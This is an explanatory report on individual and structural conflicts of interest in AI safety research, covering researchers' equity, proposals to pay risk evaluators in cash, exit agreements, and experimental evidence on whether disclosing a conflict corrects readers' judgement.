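# Individual and structural conflicts of interest in AI safety research

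## The two kinds of conflict of interest

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how developers can prevent it. Researchers test, for example, whether a model helps people build weapons or whether its safeguards work. Much of this work comes from frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, and much of the rest depends on those companies for money or access to the models. Regulators, customers and other researchers are therefore reading results from people who may gain by reporting that a risk is small. Medicine has faced the same problem with drug companies for decades.

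### What a conflict of interest is

The usual definition of a conflict of interest goes back to the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. His *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) described a set of conditions in which a secondary interest "tends to" have undue influence on professional judgement about a primary interest. The US Institute of Medicine, which advises on health policy, drew on his work in a 2009 report but changed the wording. The report's second chapter, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, refers instead to circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. "Tends to" might suggest that the influence usually occurs, while the later wording leaves that open. The rest of this report uses the 2009 definition.

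The primary interest is the goal that comes with a professional role. For a physician it is the patient's welfare, and for a safety researcher it is an accurate account of what a system can do and how well its safeguards work. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. No formula determines when influence becomes undue. The National Academies committee treated this as a matter of judgement and context, and noted research suggesting that even small gifts can sway people without their knowing it.

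Conflict-of-interest policies concentrate on money because officials can count and compare it, though the committee added that money is not necessarily more corrupting than other interests. The committee's second reason was that companies influence researchers mainly through money, since they cannot award scientific prizes. That reason applies less well to AI, because a frontier company can also offer computing power, early access to an unreleased model and a job that many people in the field would envy.

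Scholars disagree about how broad the list of secondary interests should be. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) objects to treating every kind of interest as a conflict. It opens with a 2005 Scottish tobacco case in which the judge considered Imperial Tobacco's well-paid expert witnesses less biased than the unpaid experts on the smoker's side. A similar argument is easy to make in AI, that a researcher who believes advanced AI is dangerous is as compromised as one who owns shares in an AI company. On the narrower view, readers may weigh the researcher's belief, but it is not a conflict. In this report, an individual conflict requires that the researcher personally stands to gain or lose something, which may be a job or a reputation as well as money.

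### Why a conflict is not an accusation

A researcher can have a conflict of interest without giving in to it, so saying that she has one is a judgment about her situation, not her character. Researchers nonetheless take offence, and they tend to reply by pointing to either their record or their results.

The National Academies committee responded that outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. It added that many of the people affected by a decision cannot assess its results, and those who can may do so too late to prevent the damage. Research also involves many decisions in which several choices are defensible. Readers of a safety report on an unreleased AI model are especially badly placed to assess the results because they cannot use the model to rerun the tests.

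The committee also disliked the common distinction between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts. It argued that all conflicts look the same from outside, since the observer never has enough information about motives. Once money has distorted a judgement, the matter has become something other than a conflict of interest, such as scientific misconduct, and needs different procedures.

The committee proposed judging the severity of a conflict by the likelihood of undue influence and the harm that influence could do. Likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's discretion. Harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent checks it. Shares in a small biotechnology company carry a high likelihood of undue influence, since one clinical trial can multiply their value or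 wipe it out. The lead investigator, who decides which patients enter the trial and which side effects to attribute to the drug, has more discretion than the technician who runs the assays. Similarly, in an AI company, the person who decides what score counts as dangerous has more discretion than the person who runs the test.

### Individual, institutional and structural conflicts

An individual conflict of interest belongs to a particular person and no longer affects the project once that person leaves. A structural conflict arises from how an organisation owns, funds, staffs and releases research, and from its control over access, so it remains even if different people do the work.

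The nearest term in medicine is "institutional conflict of interest". According to the Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009), this arises when the finances of an institution, or of its senior officials, put its primary mission at risk. For example, a university may hold a patent on a drug that its own hospital is testing, or a dean who decides who gets laboratory space may own a large stake in a device company. The dean's conflict is both personal and institutional, and researchers often fail to separate the two. In *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research*, Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 48 publications on institutional conflicts at healthcare providers and found that 35 also described direct financial conflicts of individuals. They often could not tell which kind of conflict a recommended remedy was meant for.

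Institutional conflict, as medicine uses the term, differs from structural conflict. The framework that Haarmann and colleagues applied counts an institution's interest only if the individual knows of it and may act on it, so it still describes one person's judgement. A structural conflict can exist without that knowledge. A junior researcher may never learn that managers closed a line of inquiry the year before she arrived, but their decision will still bias the published record.

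The other difference is the organisation's purpose. A university has a public mission and acquires financial interests on the side. A frontier AI company funds itself by selling models or by persuading investors that it will, and its safety research is part of that business. Some of these companies, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This makes them more like universities, but sales and investment still pay their researchers.

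Some medical ethicists look beyond single institutions. *Rebalancing commercial and public interests in prioritizing biomedical, social and environmental aspects* (2023), a paper from New York University's medical school, uses "structural conflict of interest" for the undue influence of one whole sector, such as the drug industry, on another, such as academic medicine. This report also applies the term to single companies. At either level, the result need not be intended. In *More Patients or Healthier Populations?* (2026), Aryankhesal, Bouzarjomehri and colleagues make that case about Iran, where specialist physicians have long dominated the health ministry and where paying doctors for each service rewards treatment over prevention. Their argument is based on one country and does not measure how much the conflict changed policy.

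### The substitution test

A rough thought experiment, not established in the literature, can help tell individual and structural conflicts apart. Imagine that every author of a publication were replaced by someone equally skilled with no personal stake, such as shares, a bonus or a job at the company to protect, and that everything else stayed the same. If the publication's slant would disappear, individual conflicts produced it; otherwise, the cause is structural.

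Suppose a company is about to sell a new model and publishes a risk report, which sets out the dangers the model might pose and the company's grounds for releasing it. The employees who write the report own shares in the company. Replacing them with disinterested authors may well improve some parts of the report. The new authors may count an ambiguous test result as a failure where the employees let it pass, or write "moderate" in the summary where the employees wrote "low".

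Replacing a report's authors leaves the other conditions unchanged. Executives have already set the launch date, which determines how many weeks are available for testing. They have also chosen which dangers to examine and how much computing power to use. Company lawyers can still edit the draft, and someone responsible for revenue can still decide whether to publish it. Even scrupulously honest new authors could omit a danger that nobody had time to look for.

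Medical researchers have made the same point. Hilda Bastian, in PLOS's *There’s Still Too Much Uncertainty About Conflict of Interest Bias*, quotes a 2024 paper on clinical research by Scott Graham and others: "the structural conditions of financial influence persist regardless of any individual's COIs". Bastian agrees that data on individuals are not enough, but warns that there is little evidence on which ties bias medical research and by how much. Without better evidence, she argues, people can stretch the idea of a conflict to discredit whatever results they dislike. The substitution test can be abused in the same way, because it sorts the possible causes of a slant but cannot show that a particular risk report is slanted.

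Having disinterested authors would often remove only part of the conflict of interest, because an author's shares can affect only the decisions that the company leaves to its authors. It may make a great difference where authors make the important decisions themselves, but it makes little where executives make them all.

Equity, meaning company shares given as pay, fits neither kind. The interest is personal, since any researcher who holds shares grows richer if the company does. But it comes from a pay policy, under which the company grants new hires shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. If a newcomer without shares replaces an author who has them, the newcomer will soon receive shares too. A researcher can remove her own conflict by selling her shares, if the company's rules allow it, but only the company can change the policy that creates new conflicts.

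A well-known case of similar entanglement in medicine is the University of Pennsylvania gene-transfer trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999. According to Haarmann and colleagues, the university, the principal investigator James Wilson and the commercial sponsor Biogen had financial ties through the company Genovo. Genovo funded the university institute that financed the trial. The university also stood to gain from the trial's success, and would still have had that stake if Wilson's had been removed.

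### Remedies in order of strength

US federal policy on government employees summarizes the remedies for conflicts of interest as the "three Ds" of disclosure, disqualification and divestiture. *Policies on Conflict of Interest*, the chapter on individuals' conflicts in the National Academies' 2009 report, arranges much the same measures as a sequence of steps.

Disclosure is the weakest remedy. The researcher tells her institution or the public about her relevant interests, but the interests remain. The committee called disclosure "essential but insufficient" because an institution has to know about a conflict to deal with it, but knowing does not resolve the conflict, and readers do not reliably correct for what they learn.

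The next step is management, which includes recusal, or withdrawing from decisions in which one has an interest. An institution may also appoint a lead investigator who has no stake, or ask the researcher to reduce a holding below some threshold. The Association of American Medical Colleges recommends a presumption that anyone with a significant financial interest in research on human subjects may not conduct it, unless the circumstances are compelling. A researcher with a rare skill in implanting a new device might qualify for an exception. AI companies can make a similar argument, since few outsiders know how their models were trained.

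The strongest remedies end the relationship or forbid it in advance. A researcher may sell her stock, resign from a board or give up the project, and some medical schools ban gifts from industry. Institutions seem to prefer milder remedies. The National Academies committee cited a study of University of California campuses, where conflict-of-interest committees required disclosure in publications and talks in 40 percent of the cases they chose to manage. They required an end to the relationship for the length of the project in 22 percent of those cases. The National Academies committee knew of no evaluation of whether any of the management strategies worked.

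The same remedies are much less effective for an organisation. A company can disclose that it paid for its own risk report, but readers already know that from the name on the cover. Recusal is difficult for a reason the Institute of Medicine described in universities, where the senior officials who would review an institutional conflict owe their standing, and perhaps their jobs, to the institution's financial health. The Institute recommended a standing committee of the governing board, with no conflicted members, at least one outsider and a public annual report. It conceded that even this committee would not be fully independent, since nobody with authority inside an institution is entirely free of its conflict.

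Divestment cannot work in the risk report example. A university can sell its shares in a start-up whose drug it is testing, but an AI company cannot give up its interest in its own model while still selling it. Such a company has to rely on governance rules, which limit what an organisation may own, pay, control or withhold and can move some decisions to people outside it.

### Who writes safety publications, and who pays

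Safety publications include academic papers and preprints, company research posts, risk reports and system cards. A system card is a developer's own account of a model's capabilities, risks and tests, released with the model. Five kinds of organisation produce most safety publications.

| Producer | Example | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | The company's sales and investors |
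| Research non-profits | Redwood Research | Foundations and individual donors, some of whom have invested in AI companies |
| Outside evaluators, which assess companies' models or safety practices | METR | Donations for some, fees from the assessed company for others |
| Universities | Academic laboratories | Public grants, foundations, company gifts |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers |

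The categories overlap. METR, for example, is also a non-profit. Independence also depends on more than the source of money. A company doesn't pay the salaries of a government institute's staff, but the institute may still need the company's agreement to test a model before release.

University research is less separate from industry than the table suggests. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from the three main machine-learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. The share of papers with both academic and company affiliations rose by about 3.6 percentage points a year, while the share with only academic affiliations fell by 2.9. Among the purely academic papers, between 15 and 20 percent named a company in their acknowledgements. The figures are old and cover machine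 learning in general. Searching for company names is also a crude method that cannot distinguish a large grant from thanks to a colleague. It would also have missed a professor who held a second post at a company and did not list it on the paper.

Money from AI companies thus reaches safety publications by several routes, only some of which involve an author's personal finances. Disclosure rules like those of medical journals mainly require information about the author. Can disclosing researchers' finances limit how a company's business model influences what the public learns about the safety of its products?

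## What safety researchers personally stand to gain or lose

A safety researcher at a frontier company usually owns shares in it. She may also be friends with its managers or hope to work for one of its rivals. Shares are the easiest of these interests to measure and have caused most of the public argument.

### How shares tie a researcher to launches

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Both vest over time, and employees who leave normally lose whatever has not vested. When Anthropic hired Krishna Rao as chief financial officer in 2024, it granted him options that vested over four years, a quarter after the first year and the rest monthly, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Terms for safety staff may differ, but on Rao's schedule, a researcher who fell out with her managers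 during her second year could forfeit more than half of her grant.

The price of the shares depends on what investors expect the company to earn, and AI companies earn money by releasing models. Suppose a researcher holds $3 million in shares, finds that a new model's safeguards fail too often, and recommends a delay. A delay that lowers the share price by 5 percent would cost her $150,000. If her recommendation has a one in ten chance of changing the decision, the expected cost to her of making it is $15,000.

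Her shares also give her a reason to be careful, because a disaster would lower their price. Suppose that launching on time carries a 2 percent chance of a scandal that halves the share price. Her expected loss is then 1 percent of her stake, or $30,000, a fifth of what the delay would cost her. Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares, so her stake gives her no financial reason to consider that harm.

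Actual price changes have been far larger than 5 percent. Anthropic's prospectus listed a share price of $17.66 at the end of 2025, Financial Express reported. In November 2026 the company sold shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO), according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. A stake worth $3 million at the earlier price would have grown to about $14 million. A researcher with gains of that size might care less about $150,000, or she might feel she has more to protect.

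Readers of a system card can already guess that its authors own shares in the company, so disclosing the shares would add little beyond the amounts and vesting dates.

Recusal works best when a conflict concerns one decision. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recused himself from the company's talks with Helion, a fusion start-up he had invested in and chaired. Recusal is less useful when a safety researcher owns shares in her employer, because she has a financial stake in every launch and her replacement would probably own shares too.

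Selling the shares would remove the interest, but it takes time. Mint reported that Anthropic's employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the day of the IPO and another 35 percent after the first quarterly results. After that, most of them must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, with a 60-day wait for many staff. At a constant price, the researcher with $3 million could sell $300,000 on the first day, $1.05 million after the results, and the other $1.65 million only through a plan. These rules stop her from selling in a hurry after an alarming test result, but they also delay her if she has just taken charge of a risk report and wants to end the conflict. She cannot sell unvested shares at all.

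### The proposal to pay evaluators in cash

Adam Scholl proposed a simpler solution in a short post, *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024). He wrote that nearly all staff at AI companies receive much of their pay in equity, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if their employers stopped building and releasing models, so almost everyone whose job is to warn of danger would lose a great deal of money by doing so. Paying risk evaluators in cash would avoid this conflict. Scholl saw this as one of the basics that companies have to get right even if making AI safe turns out to be technically easy.

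One reader who agreed with him on balance still made a case against his view. An evaluator who holds as many shares as her colleagues acts against her own financial interest when she recommends stopping a launch, and they may take her more seriously for it. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that is convincing because an insincere person would not make the sacrifice. Colleagues may also listen more readily to someone they see as one of their own. The reply was that a company should estimate the risk objectively and then do what it had decided in advance, so neither the evaluator's loyalty nor her sacrifice would matter. The reader accepted this as an ideal but did not expect companies to live up to it.

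Whether equity helps or hurts depends on where safety decisions go wrong. Evaluators who hold equity stand to lose money by raising concerns, which could make their warnings more persuasive to executives who would otherwise ignore them. But equity makes things worse if evaluators persuade themselves not to warn anyone. It also does little to make warnings credible to the public. Many people believe that AI companies warn of catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful, and they cannot easily tell which warnings cost the speaker money.

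Another objection is that lower pay would make safety jobs less attractive than jobs building more capable models, especially to researchers who care about both safety and money. A company could avoid lowering pay by replacing the shares with cash of the same value, but some applicants would still prefer shares that might quadruple within a year.

Others doubted that the companies had enough cash. One participant estimated that mid-level researchers and engineers earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. Paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would therefore cost roughly $600 million more each year. But few employees evaluate risks, and by the same estimate, paying fifty evaluators this way would cost about $30 million more a year. The objection has also weakened since 2024, because Anthropic raised about $79 billion before fees in its IPO by selling about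 956 million new shares at $83 each.

Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Only a few people run the tests, but executives decide whether to launch, and they tend to own the most shares. A rule covering only testers would leave the final decision to people with the larger conflict, but extending it to all technical staff would bring back most of the drawbacks. One participant suggested shares that pay out only if advanced AI proves safe and greatly improves the world, though someone would have to judge when that had happened.

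Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board, as "financially disinterested." The company evidently thinks that people who oversee its conduct should not profit from it, but it has not applied that reasoning to the employees who assess its models.

### Accepting the conflict

The argument resumed in November 2025, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, to work at Anthropic on the character of its model Claude. Scholl asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity in a job where he might conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe.

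Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He wrote that it could bias a safety assessment and could also give an employee a reason to put shareholders' interests above the world's. He decided to accept the shares for the time being and keep thinking about it. He did so partly to be able to donate, but he was open about also wanting financial security and money to fund his own projects and perhaps raise children. He intended to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see the shares lose value, which would make him less dependent on the money, though he might still want it.

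Carlsmith also distinguished four policies that people often conflate. A company could pay everyone in cash, pay only its safety staff in cash at the same total value, or pay safety staff less than their colleagues. It could also change nothing and leave individuals under informal pressure to refuse equity and take a large pay cut. He was unsure which norm would be best. The last option puts the whole cost of a company's pay policy on the researchers who worry about it most.

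An Anthropic employee in the same discussion doubted that equity mattered much, and could not remember ever thinking about the shares while arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. Another participant objected that this was weak evidence, because people are often unaware of what influences them. The employee admitted to being biased in many ways, but thought friends, colleagues and a stable, prestigious job distorted judgement far more than equity did.

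The same employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of the shares to charity. According to the employee, Anthropic matched such pledges three to one for relatively early staff, on up to half of their equity, and one to one for later staff, on up to a quarter. Donors can't spend pledged money on themselves, but they may still care a great deal about the charities. If Anthropic pays its match in shares, the pledge also increases the amount of money that depends on the share price.

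All this is testimony, some of it from people with a stake in the answer. No published study seems to have shown the same test results to evaluators with and without shares and compared their verdicts. Given the medical research on small gifts, it would be surprising if millions of dollars had no effect, but nobody knows how large the effect is in AI safety.

### A spouse's shares

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founder, and formerly worked at OpenAI. In early 2023, when Karnofsky was planning to work on safety standards for AI companies, a reader publicly asked him how he would handle the conflict. He replied that his wife had pledged to donate 80 percent of her Anthropic equity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He said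 he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict. He also thought he might only give advice, without formal powers, or decide he could not work in the area at all.

Karnofsky later declined to state the size of the stake, saying that readers did not need it to put his views in context. He also argued that almost everything he advocated would lower the equity's value, if it had any effect, but accepted that this would not reassure everyone.

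His role then grew. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that he had joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, he led the development of the version that took effect in February 2026. In that version, Anthropic argues that if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while competitors did not, less responsible companies could take the lead. Another reason Anthropic gave for the change was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

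That reasoning may well be right, and someone with no shares might have reached the same conclusion. It is also convenient for anyone with a large holding in Anthropic. By October 2026 it was public that Daniela Amodei held about 241.4 million shares, according to Mint's *IPO*, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. If the pledge of 2023 still covers 80 percent of them, about $4 billion would remain with the family, and a 5 percent fall in the share price would cost them $200 million. The stake was worth much less in 2023, but a reader who knew only that Karnofsky's wife owned equity could not have known how large her stake was.

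To recuse himself, Karnofsky would have had to stay away from the policy altogether, which he had considered in 2023. He could not divest, because the shares belong to his wife. Replacing him would not have removed the conflict from the work, because he reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, who held 242.4 million shares.

### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024, refused to sign, though he could not count on keeping his shares. The New York Times put his stake at about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it had never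 taken back anyone's vested shares.

In June 2024 he and twelve others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the thirteen were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. They argued that AI companies have only weak obligations to share information with governments and none to share it with civil society, so staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. According to Sherry's summary, they asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators. They also asked companies to support open criticism, so long as it protects trade secrets, and not to retaliate against employees who go public after official channels have failed.

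An exit agreement of this kind affects what a researcher publishes but may not change her private judgement. The four current OpenAI employees signed the letter anonymously, which suggests that they feared for their jobs or shares, but not that money had changed their view of the risks.

Disclosure is more useful for non-disparagement agreements than for ordinary shareholding. If a former employee says she signed one, readers know not to take her silence for approval. But according to Vox, OpenAI's agreement forbade signatories from even mentioning that it existed. Recusal is irrelevant to someone who has already left. Selling her shares before speaking would remove the threat of losing them, but employees of a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges or permits it. The effective remedy was for OpenAI to change the contract.

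### Jacob Coxon's shares

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards AI that improves itself and of gambling with people's lives. He worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model absorbs large amounts of data, rather than safety, but his case shows what people expect of someone who warns about AI. NDTV reported that Anthropic staff had to stay for six months before their stock began to vest, so he gave up his equity there by leaving two months early. He kept his shares in OpenAI.

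At Stanford University on 9 November 2026, the political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon whether his shares undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and said that he liked money. After ridicule on social media, he changed his mind. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that within days he had committed to donating the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, without specifying which.

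The usual worry about shareholders is that they will play down the risks of their company's products. Coxon was calling for political action to slow the companies, which would probably have lowered the value of his shares if it succeeded. His holding was therefore a poor reason to suspect him of exaggerating, and Reich's questions were really about whether he lived by what he said. The audience already knew from his disclosure that he owned shares, but not how many. He could not recuse himself from decisions at OpenAI because he no longer made any there. The donation removes his own gain, but some AI safety organisations will now receive more money if OpenAI prospers.

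The cases of Coxon and Kokotajlo are not good evidence that money has little influence. The public knows about them because they spoke, whereas a researcher who kept quiet to protect her shares would not appear in any list of cases.

### Jobs and friendships

A university researcher with no shares may still hope for a job at a frontier company, where she could earn more than $800,000 a year by the estimate above. She might hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses a future employer. Staff of outside evaluators face a similar temptation when they move to or from the companies they assess. People who criticize AI companies may still hope to work at one. Two months after his resignation, Coxon said at Stanford that he might go back to an AI lab.

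A safety researcher can disclose a job offer from an AI company, but a vague hope of one is hard to disclose. Recusal is more practical, and US law already requires it of federal employees, who may not take part in matters affecting the finances of an organisation with which they are negotiating for a job. A research institute could adopt the same rule for its safety evaluations. The closest equivalent to divestment would be a promise not to work for a company for some years after assessing it. It is even less clear whether job prospects soften safety findings than whether shareholdings do, because researchers' hopes leave no comparable record.

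Friendships are common in a field this small. Mathews and Goldman reported that Karnofsky and his then fiancée, Daniela Amodei, once lived with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. A friendship creates a conflict of interest when a researcher could lose it, or her standing among colleagues, by publishing an unwelcome result. The Anthropic employee who played down the influence of equity guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affects a person's views on these questions at least ten times as much as equity does, though nobody has tested this.

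Disclosing friendships exposes other people's private lives as well as the researcher's. The reader who questioned Karnofsky in 2023 noted that Open Philanthropy had generally stopped publishing such relationships in 2017. A researcher can withdraw from reviewing a friend's grant or paper, but if everyone in AI safety did so consistently, few qualified reviewers would remain. No institution can reasonably ask its staff to give up their friends. One participant in the 2025 discussion concluded that safety staff should refuse equity and make an explicit plan for resisting the opinions of the people around them. Even if friends distort judgement more than shares do, a company can change how it pays its evaluators much more easily than whom they spend time with.

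## Whether disclosure corrects a reader's judgement

Holden Karnofsky opened meetings by mentioning his wife's shares in Anthropic, and Jacob Coxon's audience at Stanford knew that he had shares in OpenAI. Their listeners then had to decide whether to believe them less, and by how much. Disclosure protects people only when they get that decision roughly right.

### The steps and the arithmetic

Disclosure works only if the author declares her interest, the reader notices the declaration and discounts her claims by the right amount, and the author does not behave worse because she declared it. Cain set out similar conditions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, and concluded that they often do not hold.

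Declarations are rare in machine learning. Hagendorff and Meding found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in only three of more than ten thousand conference papers. Readers who do see a declaration may not care about the conflict. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) cites a 2006 survey in which more than 90 percent of patients in cancer trials had little or no worry about drug companies' financial ties with researchers and institutions.

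A reader who does care still has to work out the size of the discount. A simple model shows why this is hard:

*reported value = true value + bias + error*

Bias is the amount by which an author's interests raise or lower a reported value. Error is everything else that makes the value wrong, such as bad luck in the choice of tests. Suppose a company's safety team rates the risk from a new model on a scale from 0 to 10. The true risk is 8, the team's interests lower its rating by 3, and there is no error, so it reports 5. A reader who learns that the team members own shares in the company raises the estimate by 1 to 6, which is closer to the true risk but still 2 too low.

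The reader sees only the reported 5, and he learns from the disclosure only that the bias may not be zero. If the authors were scrupulous and the true risk is 5, adding 1 to correct for bias gives him a wrong answer. The true risk could also be 4, if the authors exaggerated it because a dangerous model sounds powerful, and then adding 1 doubles his error. Knowing the exact value of the authors' shares wouldn't tell him how much to correct, because nobody knows how much bias a million dollars of shares produces.

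Readers will also correct by different amounts. If a hundred readers add back anything from 0 to 6 to a reported number, their average may be exactly right even though most of them are wrong. The disclosure also leaves them disagreeing about a number they would otherwise have accepted.

Disclosure can make a reader's judgement less accurate if it leads the author to distort her rating more. Suppose the accurate rating is 8, and an author who owns shares would report 5 if she didn't disclose them. When she does disclose them, she reports 3, because she expects readers to correct for her shares or feels that she has warned them. A reader who adds back 1 ends up at 4, which is further from the truth than the 5 he would have believed without the disclosure.

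### Advisers who exaggerate after disclosing

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on this question. According to Cain, the experiment had 147 Carnegie Mellon students value six jars of coins. Some were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more the closer they came to its value. The others were advisers, who could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

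The experimenters paid some advisers for the accuracy of the estimator's answer and told the estimators so. They paid the other advisers more the further the estimator's answer was above the true value. Half of the estimators with these conflicted advisers read a note about the payment in large bold type just below the suggestion, and the other half read nothing about it. Every adviser also gave a private estimate and could earn a bonus for its accuracy.

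| Average result | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and answer | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error against the true value | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
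| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

The advisers exaggerated about twice as much when they knew that the estimator would learn of their conflict. Estimators discounted the suggestions by about $2.50 more, but the suggestions had risen by $4, so disclosure increased the bias by more than it increased the correction.

In the table, estimators whose adviser had an undisclosed conflict did no worse than those whose adviser was paid for accuracy, because nearly everybody undervalued the jars and the inflated advice brought their estimates closer to the true value. The authors therefore also measured errors against the private estimates of the advisers who were paid for accuracy. By that standard, the average error was $3.41 with an adviser paid for accuracy, $4.52 with an undisclosed conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one. Disclosure made estimators less accurate on both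 measures. Some of the other differences are less certain, including the extra discounting, which could have been due to chance.

A second experiment removed several of these weaknesses. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had 261 people estimate the sale prices of four houses near the campus, with the same adviser throughout and feedback on the true prices in the later rounds. Honest advisers suggested about $204,000 on average, whether or not the estimators knew how the advisers were paid. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,000 when their conflict was secret and $255,000 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure, which tended to make their estimates more accurate. Loewenstein and colleagues report that they still earned less than estimators who did not know about the conflict.

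The researchers proposed two reasons for the exaggeration. In strategic exaggeration, an adviser who expects the audience to discount her advice inflates it to compensate. In moral licensing, she feels less guilty about misleading people who have been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested these separately in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* and found stronger support for licensing, as participants judged biased advice to be less unethical when it followed a disclosure. The evidence for strategic exaggeration was mixed, because some advisers toned their advice down for fear that the audience would ignore obvious exaggeration.

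Other experiments have produced the same pattern. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, paired 97 advisers with 97 advisees from the Pittsburgh public. The adviser knew that a grid contained 409 filled dots, while the advisee could see only a small corner of it. Advisers earned money if the advisee guessed too high. Their advice overshot by 29 dots on average when the conflict stayed secret and by 92 when they had to disclose it. Advisees' guesses overshot by an average of 14 dots without disclosure and 100 with it, even though advisees who received the disclosure reported trusting their advisers less.

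Robertson's *Biased Advice* (2010) repeated the coin-jar task online and found almost the same errors among estimators. Participants received the average suggestions from the original experiment, including the more exaggerated ones that advisers gave after disclosure, rather than advice from live advisers. The results therefore confirm that readers correct too little for exaggerated advice, but do not show whether a new group of advisers would have exaggerated.

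### Why readers discount too little

People tend to start from a number they are given and adjust too little, even when they know it is worthless. Psychologists call this anchoring. In an experiment they had not yet written up, Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students factual questions such as the population of the United States, which was then 281 million. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low.

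The students also read one of several warnings about where the suggestions came from. Some were told that the source wanted them to answer too high, some that it wanted them to answer too low, and some that the numbers were random. Others read a vaguer warning, modelled on financial firms' small print, that the source "may have been trying to get you to answer one way or another." The students' answers followed the suggestions, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. A note that a paper's authors "may hold equity" in an AI company is about as vague as the small-print warning.

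Cain argues that readers also tend to imagine a conflicted expert as a corrupt one who lies for money, although much of the bias is unconscious. A reader who is sure that a safety researcher would never lie may therefore see nothing to correct. Patients often accept that conflicts affect doctors in general but can't imagine that they affect their own doctor.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can increase trust. Loewenstein and colleagues note that people may take the disclosure as a sign of honesty, or take payments from a company as a sign of professional standing. In AI, the second inference is partly sound, because an employee of a frontier company usually knows more about its models than an outsider. The reader has to weigh that knowledge against her conflict of interest, using the same line about her employer as evidence of both.

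Experts may be no better at correcting for a disclosed conflict. Robertson describes a 2010 randomised trial by Gabriel Silverman and colleagues, in which physicians read abstracts reporting the efficacy of a new drug, with or without a disclosed conflict of interest. The disclosures had no significant effect on how likely the physicians were to prescribe the drug. This trial is closer to how people read safety publications than the coin-jar experiments are, since the physicians were professionals reading a scientific summary. But it is only one trial, and the lack of a significant effect does not show that physicians never discount findings when a conflict is disclosed.

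Disclosure clearly changes some readers' judgement. Robertson also cites a 2008 trial by Kevin Weinfurt and colleagues, who asked people whether they would join a hypothetical medical study. Those who learned that the researchers held equity in a company with a stake in the results were significantly less willing than those who learned of a payment for each participant or of no conflict. The trial could not show whether disclosure had left anyone better off, because there was no correct level of willingness to compare their answers with. The same difficulty applies to readers of AI risk reports, because the true risk is seldom known even afterwards.

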